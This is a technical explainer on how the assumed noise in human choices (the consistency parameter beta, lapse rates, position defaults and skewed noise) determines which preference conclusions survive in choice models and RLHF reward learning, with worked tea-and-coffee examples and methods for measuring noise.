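# How estimated preferences depend on the assumed noise in human choices

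## Noise in models of human choice

People do not always choose what they prefer, so any method that infers preferences from choices needs an assumption about how much the choices vary for other reasons. The estimates depend on that assumption. Suppose a woman makes either tea or coffee every morning, and over 100 mornings she makes tea 80 times. Presumably she likes tea more, but it is harder to tell how much more, because the same count could result if she likes tea a great deal and sometimes reaches for the wrong tin when half asleep, or if she likes the two drinks almost equally and chooses with some care.

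If u(A) is the value a person places on option A, the preference difference u(A) − u(B) is how much more she values A than B. Researchers who study preferences try to estimate this difference. Decision noise is variation in her choices that does not come from a change in what she prefers, such as variation caused by haste, distraction or a misread label. If she chooses coffee after a bad night because she really does want it then, her preference has changed and the choice is not noise, although a count of cups looks the same in both cases. The calculation uses the count in the form of log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of choosing A to the chance of choosing B. If those chances are 80% and 20%, the odds are 4 to 1 and the log-odds are ln 4, about 1.39. Equal chances give log-odds of zero.

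### The logistic choice rule

Most models connect preference differences to choices with one formula, the logistic choice rule:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(A) − u(B))))

The log-odds of choosing A equal β times the preference difference. The consistency parameter β determines how closely choices follow preference differences. Depending on their field, authors also call β the rationality coefficient, the inverse temperature or the scale parameter.

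At β = 0, the preference difference drops out of the formula, and a person is equally likely to pick either option. If the preference difference is 1, the person picks the better option 62% of the time at β = 0.5, 73% at β = 1, 88% at β = 2, and more than 99% at β = 5. As β grows without limit, the person always picks the better option, even when it is only slightly better. Only exact ties remain random, as Bierlaire points out to users of travel models in *Note on the scale parameter*.

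The rule also makes mistakes rarer as the difference in preference between the options grows. At β = 1, a person picks the better option only 52% of the time when the difference is 0.1, and 99% of the time when it is 5. This seems right for errors of judgment, such as misjudging which of two similar drinks she would prefer, but it poorly describes someone who chose without looking, because her error rate would not depend on the size of the difference.

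The tea drinker's preference difference is 1.39 divided by β, so it is 1.39 if β is 1, 0.69 if β is 2 and 2.77 if β is 0.5. We cannot determine β and the preference difference separately from her choices alone.

### One rule under several names

Psychologists, statisticians, economists and computer scientists each have a name for this rule or a close relative of it. The relative came first. In 1927 the psychologist Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the observation that one observer, shown the same pair of objects on different occasions, gives different answers. He proposed that each look at an object produces an impression, that the impressions fluctuate around a typical value in a normal distribution (the bell curve), and that the observer reports whichever object makes the stronger impression at that moment. In its simplest form, with equal and uncorrelated fluctuations,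 this gives the probit rule:

P(A over B) = Φ((u(A) − u(B)) / (σ√2))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of a single impression. Thurstone had no independent measure of value, so he used σ as the unit. On his scale, the tea drinker prefers tea by about 1.19 standard deviations of her own noise.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the logistic form to Ernst Zermelo's 1928 work on chess ratings. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. They gave each option a positive strength π and set the chance that A beats B at π(A) / (π(A) + π(B)), which is the logistic rule with β·u equal to the logarithm of π. Bradley came to the problem through taste tests, where people find it easier to compare two samples than to score one.

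In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same formula from the axiom that the ratio of the probabilities of choosing two options does not depend on what else is available. If cocoa is added to a choice between tea and coffee, it must reduce the probabilities of both by the same proportion. The axiom also implies that odds multiply along a chain. A person who picks tea over coffee at 4 to 1 and coffee over juice at 2 to 1 must pick tea over juice at 8 to 1. Log-odds therefore add, so a single scale of values can account for every pair. People may well violate this condition, and an analyst can check it against data on three or more options.

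Economists call the logistic rule the logit model. Train (2003), in *Logit*, credits the psychologist Anthony Marley with linking it to Thurstone's approach. The logistic rule results if the fluctuations follow an extreme value distribution, which is slightly lopsided, instead of a normal one. Daniel McFadden proved the converse in 1974, in the published version of McFadden (1972), *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*. Logit and probit therefore differ only in the assumed shape of the noise, and Hamilton and colleagues say that the fitted models are usually very similar. The models differ more when choice probabilities are close to 0 or 1. To move from choosing tea 80% of the time to 99%, the preference difference must grow 3.3-fold under the logistic rule and 2.8-fold under the probit.

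McFadden tested his model by forecasting use of San Francisco's BART system before it opened. In ACCESS Magazine, he recalled that the official forecast was about 15% of work trips, while his team forecast 6.3% from a survey of individual travellers. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. He added that the team was partly right for the wrong reasons, since it had overestimated how far people would walk to a station and how many would take the bus. A forecast can evidently be accurate even when some of the estimated preferences behind it are wrong.

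Noise also means something different in this work. Thurstone attributed noise to the observer, whereas McFadden began from a population whose members have different tastes, and Train defines the random term as the part of a person's utility that the researcher does not know. A low β in a travel survey may therefore be due to travellers choosing carelessly or, equally, to the survey not asking whether the household owns a car.

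AI researchers call this rule Boltzmann rationality, after the same exponential formula in physics. They use it in reward learning, which means inferring a numerical reward function for an AI system from human choices, corrections or demonstrations. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) traces one justification to papers by Ziebart and colleagues in 2008 and 2010, and *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) works it out for a person who settles for good enough. If we know only that her choices fall short of the best available reward by a certain amount on average, the Boltzmann rule is the pattern of choice that matches that shortfall while assuming the least else (formally, the one with maximum entropy). A larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller β. This is a good reason to use the formula when nothing else is known, but it is not evidence that people choose that way. The convention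 is still in use, for example in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), which models its learner with a β of zero or more.

### Lapses

Some mistakes have nothing to do with how close the options are. A person answering her two-hundredth survey question may click without reading. Modellers represent this with a lapse rate λ, the share of choices made at random whatever the options:

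P(A over B) = (1 − λ) / (1 + exp(−β(u(A) − u(B)))) + λ/2

The last term is λ/2 because a random choice lands on A half the time. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) describe a 2017 paper in which Christiano and colleagues assumed that people comparing an AI system's behaviours follow the Boltzmann rule 90% of the time and answer at random otherwise. This sets λ to 0.1 and caps the probability of choosing either option at 95%.

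At the same lapse rate of 0.1, ten of the tea drinker's 100 mornings are random and give five teas and five coffees. On the other 90 she made 75 teas and 15 coffees, a ratio of 5 to 1, so the log-odds rise from 1.39 to 1.61. The lapse rate has a larger effect when a single choice is surprising. Under the logistic rule with β = 1, a person with a preference difference of 7 picks the worse option less than once in 1,000 tries, so one such choice in a small data set greatly lowers the estimated difference. With a lapse rate of 0.1, the same choice happens about one time in 20 and barely changes the estimate.

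### Bias and disagreement

Logistic noise and lapses average out as more data bring the observed proportions closer to values the choice rule can account for. Systematic bias does not average out, because it pushes choices in one direction. If the tea tin stands in front of the coffee, the log-odds become β(u(A) − u(B)) + b, where b is the effect of the tin's position. Observing more mornings would give a more precise estimate of the sum but would not separate the preference term from the bias.

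*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses a famous case from psychology. People read about Linda, who studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most pick the second description, which cannot be more probable because everyone who fits it also fits the first. No amount of noise produces this result, because the logistic rule with β at zero or above always gives the better option at least an even chance, and lapses only pull the chances towards even. An analyst who trusts the rule would have to conclude that people value the wrong answer more.

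Researchers nevertheless use β to limit the effects of bias. Horter and colleagues lower it for comparisons that a language model flags as possibly biased, so that those comparisons have less weight in training. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that a model with a fitted β approximates many known biases well enough to improve the inferred rewards. Lowering β reduces the harm from a biased choice, but the choice still counts as evidence that the person prefers the option they chose.

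Disagreement between people is distinct from noise in one person's choices, because people with different preferences can each choose consistently. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, recounts an experiment in which two judges compared roast pork from pigs raised on three diets, with each judge tasting every pair of diets five times. The first judge chose the first diet in 1 of its 10 comparisons, and the second judge chose it in 7. When the judges' choices are pooled, the three diets win 8, 12 and 10 of their 20 comparisons, which resembles the choices of a single undecided and rather noisy judge. Thirty comparisons are weak evidence about the diets, but they show how pooling can hide disagreement.

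Thurstone wrote his law of comparative judgment for one observer judging many times. He extended it to a group whose members each judge once, but saw the risk that prejudices could split the group and made it a condition that they did not. In 1928 he applied the group version to preferences between nationalities in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, even though that study was largely about prejudice.

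The data used to train chatbots has the same ambiguity. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a project to train a language model to follow instructions, in which paid labellers comparing the model's answers agreed with each other 73% of the time. If all the labellers had the same preferences and each picked the better answer 84% of the time, two of them would agree on about 73% of comparisons (0.84² + 0.16²). They would agree at the same rate if nobody made mistakes but, on each comparison, 84% of labellers truly preferred one answer and 16% the other. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher has to measure each person's noise as well as the agreement rate.

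### Who has to assume a noise level

Everyone who estimates preferences from choices makes some assumption about noise. McFadden lists transport planning, marketing, finance, political science and applied economics among the fields that took up his method. Health researchers use the Bradley–Terry model too. *Paired comparisons with ties*, for example, analyses which of several pain creams, active or placebo, patients preferred. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm observe in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* that every logistic regression on choice data implicitly assumes the Luce rule. Builders of reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training by how well people would like them, rely on the rule for every comparison they collect.

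Many of these users omit β, which amounts to setting it to 1, as Kaufmann and colleagues note for reward learning. Transport modellers set it to 1 explicitly. Bierlaire warns them that a parameter still exists even if the data cannot identify it, and that this matters when they apply the model in a specific context. For one person answering one kind of question, β = 1 only fixes the unit of measurement, much as Thurstone's σ did. But using β = 1 for both a careful labeller and a tired one assumes that their choices are equally noisy.

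Anyone who relies on such estimates needs to know which conclusions change with the assumed noise level, and whether correcting for noise brings the estimates closer to what people actually prefer or only makes them different. If a conclusion holds at every noise level tried, they also need to know what that proves about the preference model behind it.

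## Which conclusions the noise level can change

Changing the assumed noise level changes some conclusions about a person's preferences and cannot touch others, and an analyst can usually sort them with a little algebra before fitting anything. If p is the share of choices that go to A, the logistic choice rule gives

u(A) − u(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)) / β

The tea drinker's preference difference is four times as large at β = 0.5 as at β = 2, but it is positive in both cases. No positive value of β can turn her preference for tea into a preference for coffee.

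### One noise level for every choice

Suppose she also chooses coffee over juice at 2 to 1, which gives log-odds of 0.69, and that one β applies to all her choices. With juice as the zero point, her values are:

| β | Juice | Coffee | Tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.39 | 4.16 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 2.08 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.35 | 1.04 |

The ranking is the same in every row, and so is the ratio between the gaps: her preference for tea over coffee is always twice as strong as her preference for coffee over juice. Only the sizes of the gaps change. Those sizes matter when someone compares the estimate with a quantity from elsewhere, such as a cost, a prior or a second source of preference data.

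Willingness to pay, the most a person would pay for an improvement, is also a ratio. Hess and Train (2017) calculate it in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* by dividing the coefficient on the improvement by the coefficient on price. Suppose a traveller's log-odds of taking a train fall by 0.03 for each extra minute of travel and by 0.10 for each extra franc on the fare. She would pay 0.30 francs to save a minute, or 18 francs an hour. If she had the same preferences but chose twice as consistently, the coefficients would be 0.06 and 0.20, and she would still pay 18 francs an hour.

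Changing β leaves the ratios the same, but changing other assumptions about the noise can alter them. Assuming a lapse rate changes large log-odds more than small ones, so it changes the ratios. The logistic and probit rules also give slightly different ratios for the same choices because they assume different noise shapes.

### Why choices fix only a product

A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the given kind would pin it down, under the stated assumptions. Unlimited choices would pin down every choice probability, but they would not pin down β. To see why, multiply all of a person's values by some positive number c and divide β by c. The log-odds for any pair become

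(β/c) × (c·u(A) − c·u(B)) = β(u(A) − u(B))

which is what they were before. Every choice probability stays the same, so no set of choices, however large, can favour one version over the other.

Apart from the choice of zero point, this rescaling is the only way to change the values and noise level without changing the predicted choice probabilities. If two combinations of values and noise level, (u, β) and (u′, β′), predict the same probability for every pair of options, they also predict the same log-odds, so β′(u′(A) − u′(B)) = β(u(A) − u(B)) for every A and B. If juice has a value of zero in both, then u′(A) = (β/β′)·u(A) for every option A. Choices therefore determine only the product β·u. Rescaling all the values by the same factor changes their sizes but not their signs, rankings or ratios.

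*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) states that in reward learning, if β is known, a person's choices between sequences of events determine the total reward of each sequence up to an additive constant. The paper adds that this is enough to identify the best course of action. That course can be identified even if β is unknown, because changing β only multiplies all the estimated rewards by the same positive factor, which leaves the best option the same.

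Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, reaches the same limit by calculating how much information one choice provides about β and the preference difference together. The Fisher information matrix, a standard measure of how much information data provide about several unknowns, has a rank of at most one in this case. This means that a choice is evidence about the product of β and the preference difference but doesn't help separate the two.

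The problem also arises in models that don't use the logistic formula. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) study a version of Thurstone's model in which each chatbot answer has its own average reward and its own amount of noise. Multiplying all the averages and all the noise levels by the same constant leaves every choice probability unchanged. To separate the averages from the noise levels, they add labels that record whether an answer clears a low bar and a high bar. For each answer, the shares of labels above the two bars give two equations, which determine its average and its noise in units of the distance between the bars. In their experiments, these labels came from other AI models, so the unit comes from those models and not from the people who compared the answers.

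### Separating the two by convention

Analysts still need numbers, so they fix the scale by convention, a step called normalisation. Bierlaire's convention of setting β to 1 is the most common. EPFL's *Moneymetric and heteroscedastic specification*, a tutorial on modelling travel choices, sets the coefficient on cost to −1 instead, which puts all values in Swiss francs. The analyst then has to estimate the scale, which would be 0.10 for the train traveller. Each franc of advantage would then add 0.10 to the log-odds. Models in money units still have the scale problem, although some researchers believed otherwise. Hess and Train explain that the noise level moves into the random term, where it can still differ from person to person.

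Payments can serve the same purpose. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) describes a planner who asks people to compare allocations. From their answers, the planner estimates each person's costs multiplied by that person's β. The planner then offers pairs of allocations with different payments attached and estimates β from how people respond to the money. This works because the model assigns a unit of money the same value for everyone. If a poor person responds more strongly to a small payment than a rich person does, the planner will conclude that the poor person chooses more consistently.

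A third convention makes a person's weights add up to one. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, use it to personalise AI models from a user's choices between pairs of outputs. Each output has a score on several qualities, and they assume the user gives each quality a weight. The log-odds of a choice are the weighted difference in scores divided by a temperature τ, which is 1/β. Choices alone identify only the weights divided by τ. If those quotients are 3 for accuracy and 1 for brevity, weights that add up to one must be 0.75 and 0.25, so τ is 0.25 and β is 4.

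The exact separation of the weights from β comes from the convention that the weights sum to one. A second user with quotients of 1.5 and 0.5 gets the same weights as the first, 0.75 and 0.25, and a β of 2, so she appears to want the same things but choose half as consistently. Her choices would look identical if she instead cared half as much about both qualities and chose just as carefully as the first user. The convention assigns every user the same total amount of concern, so it treats any difference in overall strength of feeling as a difference in noise. The estimated β also depends on how the analyst measures the qualities. If accuracy scores came in units half as large, the first user's quotients would be 1.5 and 1, her weights 0.6 and 0.4, and her β 2.5.

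An analyst can set β to any convenient number only if the values are free to rescale in response. Fixing both scales restricts which choices the model can represent. Shen and colleagues scale the score differences so that a weighted difference can never exceed 1, and they note that fixing τ at 1 as well would confine every choice probability to between about 27% and 73%. This would distort even the ratios between the weights. The first user picks the more accurate of two equally brief answers 95% of the time and the briefer of two equally accurate ones 73% of the time. If an analyst fixed τ at 1 and fitted the weights to unlimited data split evenly between these two comparisons, the weights would be about 0.98 for accuracy and 0.02 for brevity, and she would seem to place almost no value on brevity.

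### Noise that differs from pair to pair

Using one β for every choice is a strong assumption. Long answers take more effort to compare than short ones, and a reader may miss an important error in them. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are close in value from those that are hard because a large difference is difficult to see. Choices can split evenly in both cases. Differences between people have a similar effect when each person judges a different set of pairs. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Their β values, measured against the true angles, ranged from 0.45 to 2.70.

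Suppose, then, that each pair has its own β, still above zero, so that choices always lean towards the preferred option. The majority in each pair then gives the direction of preference but nothing about its size. Take any set of values with the right ranking. For each pair, set

β(A,B) = log-odds(A,B) / (v(A) − v(B))

where v is the proposed value. The numerator and denominator have the same sign, so this β is positive, and it reproduces the observed choices exactly. This is the second part of Xing's Proposition 3. For the tea drinker, an analyst could propose values of 0 for juice, 10 for coffee and 11 for tea. A β of 1.39 for tea against coffee, 0.07 for coffee against juice and 0.19 for tea against juice would fit as well as a single β did. Under one β, she preferred tea to coffee by twice as much as coffee to juice. Now she prefers it by a tenth as much.

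Noise that varies by pair also makes it harder to rank options a person has not chosen between. Suppose a man picks soup over salad 80% of the time and soup over pasta 60% of the time, and nobody has asked him to choose between salad and pasta. With a single β, pasta must be closer to soup in value, so he prefers it to salad. If β can differ by pair, these choices don't show which of the two he prefers. And if β can be exactly zero for some pairs, because he cannot see the difference between the options, an even split no longer implies indifference.

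The ratio of two coefficients is no longer a reliable measure of willingness to pay, but the price at which a person switches can still be used. That price depends on how she ranks the options, since it is where she stops preferring the option with the improvement and starts preferring the money. An analyst can look for it by raising the price until choices split evenly. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) describes an early use of this idea by Mosteller and Nogee, who in 1951 offered people bets and treated those accepted about half the time as worth the same as passing.

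Even the ranking is reliable only if the analyst bases it on the majority choice in each pair. Xing gives an example with three options whose true values are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, and where the noise differs by pair. In one version, people choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time, so every majority is right. In 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins 120 times and B wins 128 times. A Bradley–Terry model with one β, fitted to equal numbers of comparisons, ranks options by their total wins, so it puts B first, and more data would only make this wrong ranking more certain.

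In this case, the data do show signs of the problem. With a single β, log-odds add along a chain, so A should have beaten C 92% of the time, but it won only 60%. Xing checked for this kind of mismatch in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models. Across 15,001 votes on 32 models, inconsistencies around loops made up 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, against an average of 2.5% in simulations where a single scale was correct. An excess this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. However, the misfit was small, at 0.0034 bits per comparison, and it weakened when Xing counted ties as half-wins. It may also come from pooling many voters and questions rather than from noise that differs by pair. A single scale seems to be a good approximation for these votes.

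Elsewhere, the assumption about noise has changed the conclusion. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite work by Buschena and Zilberman on choices between gambles. The data favoured alternatives to expected utility, the standard theory of choice under risk, when the noise was assumed to be the same for every choice, but the alternatives did no better than expected utility when the noise was allowed to vary.

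Some models let noise differ by pair but limit how it differs. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) sets out He and Natenzon's moderate utility model, in which the probability of choosing A over B depends on (u(A) − u(B)) / d(A,B), where d works like a distance. The noise for A against C can therefore be no greater than the noise for A against B plus the noise for B against C. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) lists three increasingly weak conditions that such models may satisfy: strong, moderate and weak stochastic transitivity. The tea drinker picks tea over coffee 80% of the time and coffee over juice 67% of the time. The logistic rule with one β predicts that she will pick tea over juice 89% of the time, whereas strong transitivity requires at least 80%, moderate at least 67% and weak at least 50%. If she picked juice over tea most of the time, she would violate even the weak condition,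 and no ranking could fit her choices, whatever positive value β took for each pair.

Learning the ranking also takes more choices when β is lower. Xing calculates that the number needed to tell which of two options is better grows roughly with 1/β², so halving β roughly quadruples it.

### Choices that lean the wrong way

The models so far assume that β is never negative. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) drops that assumption for paid online workers and gives each worker a β between −1 and 1. A worker at 1 follows the Bradley–Terry model, a worker at 0 answers at random, and a worker at −1 systematically picks the worse option. Reversing the sign of every reward and every β leaves all the predictions unchanged. Labels from mostly honest workers can therefore be explained equally well by mostly hostile workers and the opposite ranking. To choose between these explanations, the analyst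 needs an outside assumption, such as that most workers are honest.

People can also favour a response for reasons unrelated to value. *How Indecisiveness in Choice Behaviour affects the Magnitude of Parameter Estimates* reports an experiment in which one subject looked at 7,000 pairs of coloured boxes and clicked whichever looked redder. The redder box was on each side equally often, yet the subject chose one side about 60% of the time, perhaps because it was easier to move the mouse that way.

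Xing calls a tendency of this kind a default and adds it to the log-odds:

log-odds(A,B) = η(A,B) + β(A,B) × (u(A) − u(B))

Here η is the default, and it plays the same role as the effect of the tea tin's position. The first part of Proposition 3 says that if defaults can take any value, choices are compatible with any preferences at all. The proof takes one line. Choose any values v and any β of zero or more, and set

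η(A,B) = log-odds(A,B) − β(A,B) × (v(A) − v(B))

The default is the observed log-odds minus the log-odds that the chosen values imply. With β at 1, several combinations of preference and default would lead the tea drinker to make tea on 80% of mornings. She may prefer tea by 3 and have a default of −1.61, which favours coffee. She may be indifferent and have a default of 1.39, or she may prefer coffee by 5 and have a default of 6.39. Defaults can be set this way for every pair of options at once, so comparing more options does not help. Xing notes that more choices of the same kind, a larger reward model or a prior do not help either, unless something else distinguishes preferences from defaults.

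Few people would believe in a default of 6.39, and an analyst who can put an upper bound on defaults can recover some conclusions. If no default shifts the log-odds by more than h in either direction, the analyst can still infer the sign of the preference for every pair whose log-odds are further from zero than h. For example, if defaults never exceeded 0.41, the log-odds of a 60% share, the tea drinker's 1.39 would still show that she prefers tea, but a 55% majority would not show which option is preferred.

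Defaults that depend on position are the easiest to remove. The analyst can present each pair in both orders and average the two log-odds for A, which cancels the default as long as the order does not affect β. Swapping the order does not remove a default that belongs to an option, such as a habit of picking the longer answer. Xing shows that if every option has a fixed default b and β is the same throughout, the log-odds fit a single scale perfectly, and the estimated value of each option is β·u + b. The ranking could therefore be wrong even though the data would pass the loop check that Xing applied to the Chatbot Arena votes.

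### Skewed noise

The majority of choices is also a poor guide to preference if the noise is lopsided. Suppose a diner prefers fish to pasta by 1 on average. Noise lowers the advantage of the fish by 2 on 60% of her visits and raises it by 3 on the other 40%. The noise averages zero, because 0.6 × (−2) + 0.4 × 3 = 0. The advantage she perceives is −1 on 60% of visits and 4 on 40%, so she orders fish only 40% of the time. An analyst using the logistic rule would find log-odds of −0.41 and conclude that she prefers pasta. Any other value of β would give the same wrong answer, so the conclusion would look robust.

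Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe the general result as well known to specialists but rarely stated. If the only restriction is that the noise averages zero, choices reveal no preference between any two options. If the noise is also symmetric, as logistic and probit noise are, the option chosen more often is the preferred one, because the median difference in utility then equals the average. The same paper also shows that response times can sometimes reveal the preference without assuming symmetry.

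Lopsided noise can come from ordinary variation in a person's attitude to risk. In one example, a person chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a lottery with a 1 in 20 chance of paying 20. Her attitude to risk varies between occasions, evenly over a range from cautious to mildly risk-seeking. She takes the lottery 40% of the time, but when she prefers it, she prefers it so strongly that its average utility across all occasions is about 0.05 higher than that of the sure payment.

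Whether the majority is misleading here depends on how one measures value. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues average her utility across moods, with the sure payment worth 1 in each. If one instead averages the sure sum she would accept in place of the lottery, the result is about 0.88. This is less than the payment of 1, so by this measure the sure payment is better and the majority is right. It is also debatable whether her changing attitude to risk is noise, since she may want different things on different days. Neither objection applies to the diner, because the true difference in her case is +1 by construction. To rule out a case like the diner's, an analyst needs reason to think that errors in the two directions are about equally likely and equally large.

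### What survives under each assumption

The table assumes unlimited choices and no lapses. Each row is a separate case in which defaults are zero and the noise is symmetric, unless otherwise noted.

| Assumption about how people choose | What survives | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic rule, one known β | Signs, rankings, ratios and sizes of preference differences | Only the zero point |
| Logistic rule, one unknown β above zero | Signs, rankings and ratios, including willingness to pay | Sizes |
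| β differs by pair but is always above zero | The preferred option in each pair compared, any ranking that follows from those pairs, and the price at which choices split evenly | Sizes, ratios of coefficients, and the order of options that no chain of majorities connects |
| As above, but β may be zero for some pairs | The preferred option wherever there is a majority | The meaning of an even split |
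| One β that may be negative | The ranking or its exact reverse | Which of the two is right |
| Defaults of limited size | The preferred option in pairs whose log-odds exceed the limit | The direction of preference in closer pairs |
| Defaults of any size | Nothing about preferences | Signs, rankings, ratios and sizes |
| Noise that averages zero but may be skewed in any way | Nothing about average preferences | Signs, rankings, ratios and sizes |

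## Measuring the noise instead of assuming it

An analyst can narrow the range of plausible noise levels by collecting data about the noise itself. Choices alone determine only the product of β and the preference difference, so each method adds other evidence, such as a question with a known answer, a rating, a response time or a second person's judgment of the same options. The easiest evidence to collect is a second answer to the same question.

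### Asking the same question twice

Suppose a person chooses A with probability p each time, and her two answers are independent. She reverses herself if she picks A and then B, or B and then A, so the reversal rate is

r = 2p(1 − p)

If A is the option she picks more often, solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(1 − 2r)) / 2

The tea drinker, who picks tea 80% of the time, would reverse her choice on 32% of repeats. A reversal rate of 25% implies that a person picks her usual option 85% of the time, which gives log-odds of 1.76. A rate of 10% implies 95% and log-odds of 2.89.

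Two answers to one question reveal very little, so analysts average the reversal rate over many questions. But different patterns of noise can produce the same average. A rate of 25% fits both someone who picks the better option 85% of the time on every question and someone who is certain about half the questions and chooses at random on the rest. Analysts have to ask each question many times to tell these people apart.

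Even then, repeats measure log-odds, which combine β with the preference difference. They are more informative about lapses. When a choice is obvious, the logistic noise nearly vanishes and lapses cause almost all reversals, so a lapse rate of λ produces a reversal rate of at least λ(1 − λ/2). If λ were 0.1, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, people would reverse even their most obvious choices 9.5% of the time. If they reverse those choices only 2% of the time, λ is at most about 0.02.

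Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite experiments from 1969 to 2017 in which people often chose differently when they faced the same options again. In *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani describe the test-retest reliability of standard measures of risk preference as generally low. Low reliability does not translate directly into a value of β, because reliability compares the noise with the differences between people. It can be low because people choose carelessly or because they all have similar attitudes to risk.

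Memory makes people look more consistent than they are. If the tea drinker answers the same question twice in one sitting, and half the time repeats the answer she remembers, her reversal rate falls from 32% to 16%. The formula then gives log-odds of 2.34 instead of the true 1.39.

Waiting longer gives her time to forget, but also time to change her mind, which the formula counts as noise. If everyone in a group chooses tea over coffee 80% of the time, but half of them come to prefer coffee just as strongly before the second session, the group's reversal rate is 50%, the same as if everyone had answered at random.

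Comparing how often people switch in each direction can expose some of these changes. If preferences stay fixed, people should switch from A to B as often as from B to A, because both sequences have probability p(1 − p). In a 1998 experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, 50% of people chose a healthy snack over an unhealthy one when planning a week ahead, but only 20% did a week later, when they were unexpectedly allowed to change their choice. Noise around a fixed preference would not produce this one-sided shift. However, the comparison misses changes of mind that cancel out across a group.

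### Tasks with a right answer

In a calibration task the analyst knows the right answer, and often also knows by how much it is right. She might ask which of two piles of coins is worth more. If a person picks the better option a share p of the time when the true difference is Δ, then

β = ln(p / (1 − p)) / Δ

Using several sizes of Δ also separates β from the lapse rate, since accuracy on very easy questions levels off at 1 − λ/2. With β at 1 and λ at 0.1, a person would answer correctly 71% of the time at a difference of 1, 84% at 2 and 94% at 5. An analyst who ignored lapses would compute a β of 0.89 from the first figure, 0.84 from the second and 0.56 from the third. A β estimate that falls as the questions get easier suggests lapses.

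The angled-bar experiment that Xing reanalysed is a calibration task, and it gives one indication of how much people differ. β ranged from 0.45 for the least consistent of the 25 participants to 2.70 for the most consistent, a sixfold difference. Ghosal and colleagues also measured β with a calibration experiment in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*.

It is less clear whether noise measured this way carries over to questions of preference. The general pattern does seem to carry over. People are right more often when the difference between two stimuli is larger, which Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call perhaps one of the most robust facts in psychology. They note that the same pattern appears when people choose between favourite colours, and that Mosteller and Nogee found it in bets. This supports using the same kind of curve for both tasks, but it doesn't show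 that β is the same in both.

A β from the bar task can't be applied directly to preferences, because it is measured per degree of angle and nobody knows how many degrees equal one unit of preference. The ratio between two people's β values has no units, so it is more likely to carry over, but it may still differ between tasks. Ana might be twice as consistent as Ben at judging bars only because Ben has poor eyesight, and he may know his own tastes well enough to compare chatbot answers as consistently as she does.

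A calibration task that resembles the real one reduces this worry. If labellers are comparing chatbot answers, the analyst could plant an arithmetic mistake in one answer of some pairs. This would measure how reliably a labeller spots mistakes, although her choices may be much noisier when she weighs warmth against brevity. She may also take more care if she recognises the planted pairs as a test.

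### Rating options against fixed bars

Ratings can supply the unit that comparisons lack. Fang and colleagues model the value of a chatbot answer as varying from one judgment to the next, following a normal distribution with average r and standard deviation s. Ratings against two thresholds can separate r from s, which comparisons alone cannot do.

Suppose people also say whether each answer clears a low bar L and a high bar H. Let z(L) be the number of standard deviations by which the answer's average exceeds the low bar. The analyst gets it by applying the inverse of Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, to the share of judgments that put the answer above that bar. With z(H) defined in the same way, the two unknowns are

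s = (H − L) / (z(L) − z(H))

r = L + s × z(L)

Suppose the low bar is at 0 and the high bar is at 1. If an answer clears the low bar 84% of the time and the high bar 50% of the time, z(L) is about 1 and z(H) is 0, so its average and its noise are both about 1. If another answer clears the low bar 69% of the time and the high bar 50%, its average is also about 1, but its noise is about 2. In a direct comparison, people would pick each answer half the time, so their choices would not show that one is twice as noisy as the other.

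The estimate of noise is unstable when the two shares are close together. With 100 judgments, an observed 69% could easily be off by five percentage points. An error of up to that size could put the second answer's estimated noise anywhere from about 1.6 to 2.8, even if the 50% is exactly right.

The method also assumes that people use the same momentary impression when they rate as when they compare, and that the bars stay fixed. If a reader becomes stricter during the session, the formula counts the shift as noise. If the analyst pools ratings from many people, s also includes differences in their tastes and strictness. Fang and colleagues designed their model for data with split votes, so s covers disagreement as well as decision noise.

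In a simulation, the two-bar model recovered both the averages and the noise, while models fitted to comparisons alone did not. The tests on real data are harder to interpret because AI models scored the answers in place of people. An answer with one fixed score always falls on the same side of a bar, so its labels never vary. Any noise the two-bar model learns must therefore come from differences between answers it treats as similar, which is weak evidence of how much human readers vary. Repeated ratings from the same people would be better evidence.

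### How long a choice takes

People tend to choose faster when they have a stronger preference. The usual explanation is that the brain gathers evidence for each option until one is clearly ahead, which takes longer when the options are close in value. Researchers can therefore use response times to tell whether noise is lopsided, which they can't do from choices alone.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Let v be how much more a person values A than B at the moment of choosing, noise included. She picks A if v is positive and B if it is negative, and she chooses faster the further v is from zero. If she picks A within two seconds, v must have been above some number k, and if she picks B within two seconds, it must have been below −k. The analyst doesn't know k, but it is the same for both options. By counting the choices made within two seconds, the analyst can therefore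 compare how often v is above k with how often it is below −k.

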